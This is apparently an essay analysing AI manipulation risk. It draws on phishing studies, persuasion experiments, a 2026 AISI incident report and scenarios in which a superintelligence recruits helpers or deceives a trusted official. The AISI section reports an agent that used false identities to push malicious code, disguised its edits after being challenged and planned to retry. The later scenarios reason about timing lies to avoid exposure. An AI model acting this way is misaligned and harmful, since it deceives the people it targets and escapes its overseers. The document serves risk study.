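In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), 12% of participants clicked on generic scam emails, while 54% clicked on emails that an AI had tailored to them. Emails tailored by human experts also got 54%, and those tailored by an AI with human help got 56%. A later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), adds that the AI's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. AI appears to have improved quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of people clicked on emails by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that humans had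 designed.

But the 2024 trial had only 101 participants across its four groups. Its generic emails were also arbitrary examples of real phishing, so they may have been worse than the tailored ones in ways unrelated to personal details.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, describes a much larger trial, run in 2026 with about 7,700 employees of a German university. About 10% clicked on personalized emails written by AI, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a human. The researchers conclude that personalization almost triples the click rate.

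That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers could send only generic emails to employees they found nothing about online, and those employees clicked on them less often than other people did. Among employees who had information online, 32 of the 547 who received a generic email clicked on it, or about 6%. For comparable people, then, personalization less than doubled the click rate.

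More information didn't make the emails more effective either. When the researchers divided people into three groups by how much the AI had gathered about them, the click rate was 12.7% in the group with the least information, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% in the group with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that with longer profiles, the AI tended to paraphrase and drift away from the concrete details, which may explain the lower rate. People with a large public presence may also receive more suspicious email and have learned to be careful, although they were only slightly less likely than others to click on the generic emails.

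A human expert did far better with the same kind of information. Of the 99 people who received emails written by a senior researcher, 24 clicked. This suggests that skill in using personal facts can matter more than the number of facts. The AI-written emails came from small models run on the researchers' own computers, so a stronger model might close much of the gap. *AI Goes Phishing*, published by BIFOLD, an institute that took part in the research, notes that the employees had received security training and knew the trial was coming, so click rates may be higher elsewhere.

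Personalizing each email cost about three cents. At that price, an attacker can approach thousands of people and tailor each approach. Anyone who argues that a manipulator can't learn about everybody has to explain why it would need to know more than it can find this cheaply.

Personal details may also affect whether people report an email. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of workplace detail, from the name of their employer up to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. People who said they wouldn't click reported the more detailed emails less often and deleted them more often.

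In the repeated-attempts model, that would help the system in two ways. If tailoring raised the share of people who agree from 2% to 4% and halved reporting from 10% to 5%, its chance of succeeding before being discovered would rise from 17% to about 45%. But the workers in the survey knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do. Wrong or vague details also made them suspicious, so careless tailoring could increase reporting.

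The trials are good evidence that a system could trick someone into a small mistake, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit an accomplice. People who click on a link usually don't know they are doing anything dangerous, whereas a technician who agrees to hide a sample knows the danger and breaks a rule on purpose.

### From beliefs to actions

For Google DeepMind's tests of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. They also measured small actions, and the results varied by topic. On investment, people who had talked with the AI were more likely than those who had read information cards to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy, but not detectably more likely to ask for a professional adviser. On public policy, they were more willing to sign a petition, but the researchers detected no difference in donations. On health, the researchers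 detected no difference in either action they measured.

So even a manipulator that succeeds with one request can't assume it will succeed with another that seems similar. The researchers also compared people in India with those in Britain or the United States, and in 22 of 24 tests they found a significant difference in how often people changed their beliefs or acted. A system that learns that 2% of Californian technicians will help could find a quite different figure in Mumbai.

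### The agent and the software maintainer

In the summer of 2026, AI agents tried to manipulate strangers during a cybersecurity test rather than an experiment on persuasion. The *Incident Report* (2026), published that August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes what happened. AISI had given the agents a difficult challenge and had deliberately left them connected to the internet with some safety filters off. No one had told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically told them not to.

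In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

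AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 independent incidents.

The case shows that a current model can decide on its own to manipulate a stranger and can look for information about that person first, so it is harder to assume that a system would know only what its designers told it about people. The agent also seems to have relied mainly on a general tactic, making it look as if several people agreed with it, rather than on private information about the maintainer.

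One refusal is very little evidence of how often such attempts would succeed, since a method that works nine times out of ten still fails once. The maintainer's job was also to examine code from strangers, so the agent had chosen someone who routinely looked for exactly this kind of problem. AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases, because it depended on people being vigilant. AISI also isn't sure when the agent knew it was dealing with real people, which matters for judging the agent's motives but not whether the tactics could work.

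The refusal didn't end the attempt either. The agent considered starting again under a new identity, and AISI stopped the runs only after its security team noticed unusual network traffic. AISI has since decided to monitor such tests as they happen. In the repeated-attempts model, such monitoring raises r, the chance that a failed attempt is the last one.

### Four scenarios

What the system has to know differs greatly between four scenarios.

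| Scenario | What the system must know | Where it could learn this | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting mass opinion | Which messages work on average | Tests on similar people | Persuasion and campaign experiments |
| Recruiting any helper | Who could do the task, and how to reach them | Directories, job descriptions and people's replies | Phishing trials |
| Persuading a named stranger with authority | Her interests, her powers and whom she would consult | Public records, her writing, her colleagues and conversation with her | The human expert's phishing emails and the AISI incident |
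| Persuading an official who relies on the system daily | Which claims she checks, and how | Its ordinary work for her | A five-day experiment with an AI that remembered people |

Shifting mass opinion needs the least knowledge about individuals and has the strongest evidence behind it, including the contest in which AI models beat expert persuaders. Individual refusals don't matter, because no particular person has to agree. If campaign contact persuades one voter in 800, then reaching ten million voters would change about 12,500 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the system would have to get people's attention, and its opponents would be trying to persuade the same voters.

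If a superintelligence needs any willing helper rather than one particular person, its chance of finding one depends mostly on how many people could do the job. Suppose that one qualified person in a thousand would knowingly help. If a thousand people are qualified, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is willing. If only ten are, the chance is 1%. The phrase "any willing person" can therefore be misleading, because a task that needs rare equipment or a security clearance may leave almost as few candidates as a task that needs one particular person. Professional communities can also warn their members, as banks warn customers about fraud. Recruitment is most plausible for harmless-looking tasks that many people can do, such as receiving a parcel or running a routine test.

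The argument for local knowledge is strongest when the target is one named stranger. The system may get only one or two attempts, and it can't make up for a low success rate by asking somebody else. In the German trial, a skilled human with a few minutes' research got only about a quarter of people to click on a link. Persuading someone to use her authority improperly should be harder, and she may also need a colleague's signature. But a scenario has this form only if the named person is irreplaceable. If she has a deputy with the same powers, or will hand over the post next month, the system has other people to try.

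The critics' usual objection is weakest when the target is an official who uses the system every day. The system can already communicate with her, remembers her work, and may have earned her trust by being useful. It may not need to persuade her of anything dramatic, since she already acts on its summaries. It mainly needs to learn which of its claims she will check, which it can do by watching her work.

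The direct evidence for this scenario is also the thinnest, since the AI in the five-day experiment wasn't trying to manipulate anyone. The official also has advantages that a stranger lacks. She can notice when the system's advice changes, and one exposed lie could destroy the trust it depends on. If each false claim independently has a 5% chance of being exposed, a system that makes 20 of them has only a 36% chance that none is exposed (0.95²⁰). A single well-timed lie would be much safer for the system, and a short experiment would probably miss it.

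### How official assessments rate the risk

Official assessments describe manipulation as a serious concern but not as an established route to catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, says AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. It describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread, and says it could grow as systems improve. The report came out before the contest with expert persuaders, so its comparison with humans now looks cautious.

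Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most severe risks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that it had not reached the framework's critical level for manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would address it through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them.

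Google's critical level concerns a model that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm at scale. That describes swaying mass opinion better than it describes manipulating the technician. A model could have a small average effect on thousands of participants and still be able to manipulate one official who has trusted it for years. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out highly personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable people.
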